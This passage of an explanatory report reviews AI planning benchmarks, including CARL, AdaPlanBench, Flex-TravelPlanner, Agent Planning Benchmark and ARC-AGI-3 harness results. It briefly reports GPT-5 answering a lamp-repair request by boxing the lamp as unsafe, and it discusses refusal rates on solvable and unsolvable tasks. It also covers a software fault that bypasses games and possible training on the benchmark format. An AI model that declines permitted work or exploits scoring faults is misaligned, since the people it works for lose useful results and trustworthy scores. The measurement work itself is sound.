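A model that ignored the rule would score 0, but one that responded to it with nonsense could score higher than 0.75, because the bonus rewards any change in output, whether or not it is correct. The task reward therefore has to steer the model toward correct output. When Qi and colleagues raised α to 0.01, accuracy on Blocksworld fell far below that of ordinary training.

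The bonus is most useful when every attempt fails, since the task reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. Qi and colleagues report that a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, failed to learn Blocksworld from ordinary reinforcement learning but made gradual progress with CARL. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the results were as follows:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | CARL |
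|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, valid plans | 31.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| TravelPlanner, plans meeting every constraint | 2.2% | 45.0% | 56.1% |
| T-Eval (planning with software tools), F1 score | 84.2 | 87.3 | 88.1 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. CARL's lead on Blocksworld was 17 problems out of 500, which could be chance, though it was also ahead with other models. The "constraints" in this test are the standard rules of Blocksworld, so the test has no added rule. TravelPlanner is more relevant because each itinerary request has its own limits, such as on budget, food and accommodation. CARL's lead there was 20 plans out of 180.

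Formalizing can do better still on TravelPlanner. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier system that combined GPT-4 with an SMT solver and met every constraint in 93.3% of plans. It took an average of 245 seconds per request, compared with about 10 for CARL. Qi and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly because the earlier system ran in a different mode of the benchmark and relied on prompts tailored to the task.

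It is unclear whether CARL's gains extend to new types of constraint, because no experiment tested it on a type left out of training. The closest experiment trained on TravelPlanner and tested on TripCraft, a travel benchmark that adds public transport timetables and event availability. The share of plans that met all the hard constraints (those stated in the request) was 14.8% before training, 21.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.7% after CARL. Only 1.1% of plans met every requirement after CARL, compared with 0.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

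Qi and colleagues also tested the Blocksworld-trained models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with no explicit constraints. Models trained with CARL succeeded on 21.1% of the tasks, more than the 18.8% after ordinary training but slightly below the 21.9% before any training. They conclude that CARL gives models a general mechanism for attending to constraints, which is a strong claim given these results. A direct test would be to train a model on travel requests that limit only budget and food, then measure whether it respects limits on accommodation.

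## Household plans with constraints revealed only when broken

Huang and colleagues wrote their extra rule into the prompt, so every model could read it. People often mention a limit only after someone proposes to break it. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models this way in *AdaPlanBench*, using 307 household tasks. A model proposes a complete plan, is told which hidden constraints the plan broke, and tries again.

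A model could guess a likely constraint before anyone mentions it. Once it learns of a constraint, it has to remember that constraint in every later plan. When the usual methods are gone, it has to find an unusual one that works. The strongest models seem to fail mostly at this last step.

### Blocking the obvious solutions

The tasks come from MacGyver, an existing collection of puzzles about solving practical problems with a few given objects. Liu and colleagues removed the lists of permitted objects, which left plain requests such as how to get the wrinkles out of a suit. They then built the hidden constraints from plans that language models had proposed:

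1. Three models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Flash) each write several plans for the task.
2. Another model lists the tools in those plans. A tool can become a world constraint, such as "there is no iron at home". The model also infers what a user might dislike about the tool and writes a user constraint, such as a worry about tools that generate high heat.
3. The program merges duplicates, and the three planners write new plans that avoid everything on the list so far.
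4. After each of three rounds, GPT-5.4 removes constraints that are vague, that contradict one another or that would rule out the original puzzle's solution.

The first round of constraints blocks the most obvious methods, and later rounds block their replacements. A task has about 21 constraints on average after the first round, 41 after the second and 80 after the third, split roughly evenly between world and user constraints. The main results use the constraints in place after the second round.

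No ordinary home lacks so many common objects, so a model's score doesn't estimate how often its plans would work in a typical house. But the design makes it hard for a model to succeed by repeating the standard answer.

### A jar of pickles, turn by turn

In one task, the user can't get a good grip on the lid of a pickle jar. The medium version has 6 world constraints and 14 user constraints. The plans below are invented, but the constraints and their disclosure rules are the published ones.

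1. The model suggests running hot water over the lid and twisting it with rubber dishwashing gloves. The house has no such gloves. The user also dislikes using cleaning gloves around food and doesn't want water over the lid. When a plan breaks both kinds of constraint, the feedback covers only the world constraints, so the model learns only that the gloves are missing.
2. The model keeps the hot water and replaces the gloves with a dry dish towel. This breaks no world constraint, so the user now objects to the water.
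3. The model suggests prying up the edge of the lid with a butter knife. There is no butter knife. The user dislikes prying too, but doesn't mention it yet.
4. The model replaces the knife with a teaspoon. The user objects to prying under the lid, to levering with rigid tools and to wedging metal into tight gaps.
5. The model suggests holding the jar against the body and twisting the lid with the dry towel. None of the 20 constraints seems to forbid this, so the interaction ends.

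If the fifth plan had brought back the hot water, it would have repeated a violation. The attempt fails if the model goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint, unless it has found a valid plan.

In the hardest version, the towel no longer works. The user also objects to wrapping flexible sheets tightly around a lid and to twisting hard without something rigid to steady the jar. It is hard to see what solution remains, although the filtering is supposed to preserve the original puzzle's solution.

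### Plans that break no rule and don't work

A plan that satisfies every constraint must also pass a quality test. Three language models score it from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: availability of the tools, physical plausibility, order of steps, effectiveness, concreteness, safety, awareness of side effects, and independence from outside help. The plan passes only if the three scores for each quality average at least 4, so scores of 4, 4 and 3 for effectiveness would fail it.

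| Model | Accuracy (constraints and quality) | Constraints satisfied | Share of those passing on quality | Repeated violations per task, world / user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.75% | 89.58% | 76% | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.89% | 85.34% | 73% | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.32% | 90.23% | 48% | 0.07 / 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.35% | 67.75% | 63% | 0.97 / 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.53% | 76.97% | 46% | 0.46 / 0.90 |
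| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.53% | 91.21% | 38% | 0.12 / 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.32% | 83.71% | 35% | 0.11 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.92% | 80.13% | 22% | 0.15 / 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.26% | 73.62% | 23% | 0.30 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.38% | 82.35% | 17% | 0.24 / 0.61 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints more often than any other model, but only 38% of the plans that did so passed on quality, compared with 76% of GPT-5's. For a clogged toilet, one of its plans was to pour in a large bowl of ice cubes and flush, so that the ice would push the blockage through. This would not work, because ice floats. For a wrinkled shirt, it suggested leaving the shirt under a mattress for an hour. GPT-5 also produced plans like these. When asked to repair the damaged wiring of a table lamp, it proposed labelling the lamp as unsafe, packing it in a box and putting it on a high shelf.

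Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak effectiveness and physical plausibility. Their full scores suggest another cause for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lowest average was 3.68, for awareness of side effects. GPT-5 averaged 4.76 on that quality, the largest gap between the two models. Some of Gemini's plans may therefore have failed because they left out precautions, even though the method would have worked.

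The size of the gap also depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, accuracy was 84.69% for GPT-5 and 68.73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of 16 percentage points. With a pass mark of 4, the difference was 33 points. The choice of 4 exaggerates Gemini's weakness, but GPT-5 led at both marks.

### Remembering a constraint

The ten models averaged 0.30 repeated violations of disclosed world constraints per task and 0.50 of disclosed user constraints. The second figure is probably too low because it counts only violations reported in the feedback, which leaves out user constraints whenever the plan also breaks a world constraint.

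Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 repeated about the same number of violations per task, 0.38 and 0.39. But GPT-5 had more disclosed constraints to track, with very roughly 28 per task for GPT-5 and 17 for Gemini. These estimates multiply each model's average rate of disclosure by its average number of turns.

To find out how much forgetting mattered, Liu and colleagues gave four models a complete list of the disclosed constraints at every turn. The share of final plans that satisfied the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15%, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models. A model still has to come up with a method that works, and the list doesn't help with that.

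In another experiment, models whose plans met the constraints but failed on quality were told which qualities were weak and given up to six more turns. Accuracy rose by around 10%, but the models broke older constraints as they fixed the newest problem. The share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by roughly 40% for two open-weight models and 20% for two proprietary ones.

More constraints also made the tasks harder. Accuracy and the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell from the first set of constraints to the second, and again to the third. Plan quality also generally declined over the turns of an interaction, though less for the stronger models. That decline is weaker evidence because tasks with an easy solution end early, so the later averages cover the harder ones.

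User constraints alone were harder than world constraints alone, and the two together were hardest. One preference can rule out many methods. A dislike of prying, for example, excludes the butter knife, the teaspoon and every similar tool.

### Guessing a constraint in advance

The benchmark measures foresight poorly because its prompt lets models assume that tools are available and start with a normal plan. The prompt also requires exactly one plan with no alternatives, so a model can't ask whether the user owns an iron.

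The more accurate models broke more new constraints per turn. GPT-5 broke about 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3.0, and across the ten models accuracy correlated at about 0.9 with the rate for each kind of constraint. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more varied plans after each objection. But longer, more detailed plans also use more objects, which creates more ways to break a constraint. GPT-5 may also plan in similar ways to GPT-4.1, whose plans supplied some of the constraints. Ten models, three of them from one family, are too few to separate these explanations.

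### How reliable the scores are

GPT-5.4 checked each plan for broken constraints. Human annotators reviewed 166 turns from 30 interactions, and GPT-5.4's list of violations exactly matched their majority view in 89.76% of those turns. This is good agreement for a single turn, but an interaction has five or six turns. If errors were independent, about 45% of interactions would contain at least one disagreement. A single wrongly reported violation can lead the planning model to abandon a good plan.

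The three quality judges were the same models that had supplied the plans for the constraints. Eight annotators with PhD-level training also rated the final plans of 240 interactions, and more than 80% of all scores were within one point of the judges' average. But a one-point difference is often enough to change whether a plan passes. Exact agreement was lowest on physical plausibility and effectiveness, the two qualities that Liu and colleagues emphasise in explaining the failures. The annotators did not attempt the tasks, so there is no measure of how many of the 307 tasks a person could solve under the same constraints.

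The stopping rule accounts for nearly all the cases in which a model never satisfied the constraints, about 18% on average. Only one GPT-5 attempt reached the maximum of 20 turns. Liu and colleagues argue that waiting longer before stopping would mostly lengthen the interactions, but under this rule a model that needed one more reminder counts as a failure. An interaction also ends as soon as a plan satisfies the constraints, even if the plan is poor, so the model can improve it only in the separate experiment with quality feedback.

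In an online discussion of *AdaPlanBench*, a reader asked whether the balance between world and user constraints affects the results. A respondent agreed that a test with a deliberately uneven mix would be useful.

None of the ten models Liu and colleagues tested as planners is from Anthropic. They used GPT-5.4 only as a judge, and they didn't test GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. GPT-5's 67.75% is a 2025 model's result, so it doesn't show the limit of current systems.

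### Requirements added during a conversation

A user can also add a requirement that the current plan may already meet. In *Flex-TravelPlanner*, Oh, Kim and Oh (2025) gave models the requirements from 120 TravelPlanner requests either all at once or over two or three turns. They tested only GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old. Their framework lets a user revise an earlier requirement, such as cutting the budget from $1,700 to $1,500, but the experiments only added new ones.

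Plans met the budget much more often when it was the last requirement given. When the budget came last in two-turn conversations, GPT-4o's plans met it 63% of the time and Llama's 67%, compared with 47% and 45% when the budget came first and a requirement about the room or food followed. This is probably because a new budget prompts the model to check the cost of the whole trip, while a new room rule prompts it to change the hotel without adding up the total again. The budget was still in the conversation, but the models did not apply it to the revised plan.

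The models also gave too much weight to the latest request when it was optional. In 134 further conversations, the user set a firm budget and then asked, "if possible", for a type of restaurant the budget couldn't cover. GPT-4o broke the budget to satisfy the preference in 59% of cases and Llama in 62%. This resembles the quality-feedback experiment, in which newer models addressed the latest complaint but broke older constraints.

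Gradual disclosure isn't always harmful, though. Llama met more of its requirements when they arrived over several turns than when it received them together.

### Recognising that a task cannot be done

GPT-5's plan for the lamp fixed nothing, but the prompt required a plan and gave the model no option to report that it had found no repair. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would correctly refuse unsolvable tasks. They made 400 such tasks from 100 solvable ones for software agents by adding contradictory constraints, leaving out necessary information, removing a necessary tool or making a necessary image unavailable.

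In a separate test of 300 cases, a tool returned an error and the experimenters supplied a substitute. The last column shows how often each model switched to the substitute.

| Model | Refused: contradiction | Refused: missing information | Refused: tool removed | Refused: image unavailable | Used substitute for broken tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% | 78% |
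| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% | 78% |

Each refusal rate comes from 100 cases, so it is uncertain by up to about 10 points either way. The differences between columns are much larger than that for most models. All six models usually noticed a contradiction, which is visible in the text of the task. Missing information is harder to notice because the model has to work out what the task needs and then see that it is missing. This is close to guessing a constraint in advance, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed missing information more than half the time.

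When an error message showed that a tool had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B switched to a substitute in more than three-quarters of cases. Yet they rarely refused when a necessary tool was missing and nothing could replace it. In that test the tool was just absent from the list, with no error message, so a model that responds well to errors may miss the problem because it never checks the list.

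A model that refused every task would score 100% on the unsolvable cases, so a high refusal rate is only useful if the model also attempts the tasks that can be done. The broken-tool test partly checks this, because a substitute was always available. None of the 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested refused in more than 2% of those cases. By contrast, o1-preview wrongly rejected some solvable Blocksworld problems when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings.

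## Games with no stated rules or goals

When a plan in AdaPlanBench broke a hidden constraint, the feedback named the constraint in plain English. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, provides no explanations, so the player has to work out from changes on the screen what the controls do, which moves fail and what counts as winning. The best language models scored below 1% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what the software around it kept between moves.

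### What the player sees

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, describes the design of these games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press one of up to five keys, undo an action or click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on a few basic ideas, for instance that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

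Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with old ones. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called ft09 in which clicking a tile changes its colour. Small patterned tiles show which neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ. Later levels introduce controls that change several tiles at once, so fixing one tile may spoil another. A player who has been correcting tiles one by one has to try that plan again to discover that it no longer works.

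ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can finish them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a competition and stay secret. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

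### Checks for novelty and luck

ARC-AGI-3's designers had to avoid games that resembled existing video games or each other. To test for resemblance within the set, they wrote programs that solve the games. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the total length of two separate solutions. For example, if each game needs 200 lines on its own, the pair would fail if a program of 200 lines or fewer solved both. The reasoning is that games with a common principle can share most of their code. The published test only compares ARC-AGI-3 games with each other, so avoiding resemblance to existing video games presumably depended on the designers' judgement.

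Automatic checks ruled out levels that a player could win by luck. Random play of up to a million steps had to fail on every level after the tutorial, and the general limit was one win in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels can be easier, and random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 attempts.

### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took. ARC Prize calls it Relative Human Action Efficiency. For one completed level it is

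S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Reasoning between moves costs nothing.

ARC Prize's 1% example illustrates the formula but could not occur in an official run. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the run in the example would end after 50 actions with a score of 0 for that level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

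ARC Prize sets the baseline h to the median number of actions used by people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. If the number of finishers is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, which earns 0.25, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15. The overall score is the average over all games.

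The figure of 1.15 limits how far one very short solution can compensate for slow ones elsewhere. The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the limit, which allows 132%. Either way, the cap on each game keeps the total at or below 100%.

The launch scores below come from the paper's April 2026 version, which uses this baseline and cap. The later official scores appear to use the same ones. ARC Prize's September report describes the same baseline less precisely, as the median among people who completed each level.

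A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above the average person's score, because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scores during 2026

These are scores on the semi-private games:

| Month | Model | Score |
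|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
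| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 Sol was the first frontier model that ARC Prize verified as finishing a whole game, and its full evaluation cost close to $20,000. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without separating the two harnesses. If the scores come from the Provider Adapter, the right comparison is Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. The order of the top models means little, because Astra's scores on the Provider Adapter ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across its settings.

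Many smaller models still fail at these games. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require the player to gather evidence by acting, and some models that can infer a rule from given examples may be poor at this.

### What a model keeps between moves

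OpenAI published its analysis five days after Opus 5 took the record. Its staff had read transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's play and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on each turn.

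The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the history holds at most about 42 screens. People take about 50 actions to finish level 6 of the public game vc33. The harness could therefore delete a level's first screens before a model finished the level, even if the model played as efficiently as a person.

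OpenAI changed two settings when testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarized old history instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The public games are the easier ones, and OpenAI was testing its own model. It doesn't say how much each setting contributed.

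In September ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, as it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory tools, which in Astra's case preserve its hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before acting.

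| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at max effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at high effort. When both are run at max effort, the gap is 36 points. More reasoning usually helped a lot with the Standard harness, probably because Astra had to rebuild its understanding from its notes on every turn, but it made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A full run at max effort cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

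In the last row of the table, Astra unexpectedly did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps without hidden reasoning it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. If "none" means that Astra produced no hidden reasoning, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, yet the score still rose by 61.5 points. This would suggest that most of the gain comes from keeping a better record of the game.

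Astra's weights were the same with both harnesses, so differences in training don't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that Astra could discover the rules of nearly every game but often lost what it had discovered on the Standard harness. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument about the value of memory in an uncertain world. But Astra's result also required a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% on the easier games with both settings switched on.

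### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize originally allowed no harness beyond a bare interface for official scores, because a generally intelligent system should not need task-specific help from people. It had some evidence that such help transfers badly. In one early test, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The researchers had designed the harness around three other games.

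OpenAI's two settings are different because they are general features of its products. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings if any customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

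Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but that is a weak objection to the score because each company can use its own equivalent. Google and Anthropic models also passed 97% within about two months, whichever harness produced those figures.

The Standard harness measures whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use these models in practice. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant for predicting whether a deployed system could cope with unfamiliar rules, provided that system has the same memory.

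### How earlier models failed

In May, before OpenAI's objection, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and published the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was noticing a local effect without forming a general rule. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus identified in its reasoning that one control rotated the container by step 4, and that another applied the paint by step 6. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored 0%.

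Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, among others. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that ls20 doesn't have. The disguised Sokoban problems didn't carry this risk, because they kept Sokoban's rules.

A model could win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly reasoning that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough for the plan to work anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

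The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but rarely committed to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect in its reasoning but then moved on to theories involving Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

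The harness may account for part of this. A model that loses its reasoning after each move will struggle to combine an observation from step 4 with one from step 6, or stay with a good theory. OpenAI made this argument about its own models, and the gains from retained reasoning support it. But the harness doesn't explain why a model would settle on Breakout. A month later Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, was better at reading the screen as a system of objects but still committed to a wrong subgoal, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

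Players can draw analogies with familiar games and still succeed. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud while they played the 25 public games. Analogies with knowledge from outside the game appeared in 37 of 144 successful human attempts (26%) and 26 of 119 successful attempts by language models (22%). One person thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. The successful models corrected 451 of 593 wrong conclusions about a game's mechanics (76%), and the people corrected 11 of 15 (73%). The study covers only successful attempts, so it can't show how often a bad analogy led to failure.

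### Astra's notes and its action counts

On the Standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation it invented during play. In s5i5, a game with extendable mechanisms in different colours, one note read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered plan for the mechanisms with colour codes 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which coordinates to click for each operation. In another game, a note listed the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

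Notes like these address the failure in cd82 because they turn separate observations into rules and steps that a later turn can use. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise. ARC Prize doesn't report a test without the notation, so the notation may be a cause of Astra's success or just a sign that the model already understands the game.

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, because it assumed models would need more exploration.

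The comparison has some limits. At most ten people tried each game, so the baseline for each level comes from the few who finished it. They also played without a scratch pad, while Astra had a record of its earlier play. Actions are also only one measure of effort. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost much more. A full run on the 55 games cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempted game plus a $5 bonus for finishing.

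### A world model written as a program

A model can also record what it learns about a game as a computer program that predicts what each action will do. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, built a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes such a program in Python and revises it during play. It works as follows:

1. The system stores every screen, action and result, and converts each screen into a list of objects with types and properties.
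2. It runs the stored moves through the program and compares the predictions with what happened. If a prediction is wrong, the system abandons its current plan, collects a few related examples and has the model rewrite the program.
3. Once the program reproduces the whole record, a planner runs it forward to find a series of actions that should reach the suspected goal.
4. If the planner finds none, the system tries an action whose effect is still uncertain.
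5. It carries out the chosen actions and returns to step 1.

The goal is also a guess, which the program includes as a rule for when the level should end. A plan that fails to win the level is still useful because it exposes an error in the guessed rules or goal.

To choose experiments, the system counts how often each action has had each effect on each type of object. It estimates the probability of an effect as

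(1 + number of times the effect occurred) / (m + n)

where m is the number of possible effects and n is the number of observations. Suppose that clicking a grey tile has two possible effects. After ten clicks with the same result, the formula gives that result a probability of 11/12. If five clicks turned the tile red and five did nothing, each effect gets 6/12. The games involve no chance, so a mixed result implies that the program has missed a distinction, perhaps that some of the tiles touch a wall. The system then looks for a property that separates the two groups and tests it. Without this part, the score fell by 20 points.

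OPINE-World finished 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4%, which Courtis and colleagues compare with 1.5% for Opus 4.8 alone. The gain is very large, but the comparison probably overstates it, because the 1.5% matches the model's official score on the semi-private games, which are harder.

A written program is easier to inspect than the taxi models, whose map of Manhattan Vafa and colleagues had to infer from the directions the models gave. Anyone can read the program's rules and check them against the recorded moves. A program that passes this check can still be wrong about moves nobody has tried, so the system needs to experiment as well as plan.

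Astra did something similar without being told to use this method. In a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards as these appeared in the game. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with the screen.

People designed the loop that OPINE-World follows, and models are less reliable at improving such designs themselves. Lehmann and Vahdati had models build their own harnesses, play five public games and revise the harnesses twice. Across 27 attempts, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 points on 20 games on which the models had received no feedback. The 95% interval for the 2.8-point gain is −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average gain on those 20 games could be zero. Much of the improvement seems to have been specific to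 the five games.

### How new the games were

ARC Prize keeps its test games secret, but the format is public, so a company could weaken that protection by training a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model whose reasoning correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned that numbering.

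Opus 5 was the first major case for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. The company could therefore have trained it for such games, but the timing isn't evidence that it did, let alone that it used the test games themselves. The same caution presumably applies to Astra and the models that followed.

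Guanghan Ning compared models on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre.

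Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. He argued that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual puzzle could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. Both accounts fit a model that reasons somewhat better in general and has had extra practice at games like these. Measuring how much each contributes would require results from many unfamiliar puzzles.

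*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) makes a broader criticism, claiming that simple strategies can solve all 25 public games. It reports that a single blind action solves ten games, one action repeated 50 to 200 times solves eight, and the rest need only slightly more. A player using these strategies would not need to discover any rules.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the design of the games. Each game has at least six levels, and a million random steps must not beat any level after the tutorial, so one action could not legitimately finish a game. Liew also reports a software fault that lets a player bypass 18 of the games in one step by sending a click without coordinates. In his runs on ft09, the software logged an error just before each win, and he says he has not confirmed how the wins happened. His own random player solved none of five games. Many of the "solutions" most plausibly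 exploit faults in the software or involve only the easy first level.

Liew's conclusion that the public games are a poor test is better supported. ARC Prize also excludes public scores from its official leaderboard, because the public games are easier and developers can study them. This affects the results for OPINE-World and for several human-built harnesses, which, according to Lehmann and Vahdati, have reached 100% on the public set. It doesn't affect Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from the semi-private games.

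Even the private games have unfamiliar mechanics but share the same kind of grid, controls and basic ideas about objects and space. Some public games also resemble well-known puzzles. In the study by Liu, Warrier and colleagues, one model related a game to peg solitaire and another interpreted ft09 through the puzzle Lights Out, and both succeeded. The current games mostly combine familiar elements in new ways, and few introduce a wholly new kind of constraint. Liu, Warrier and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include mechanics that contradict what players expect from experience.

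### Fixed rules that the software enforces

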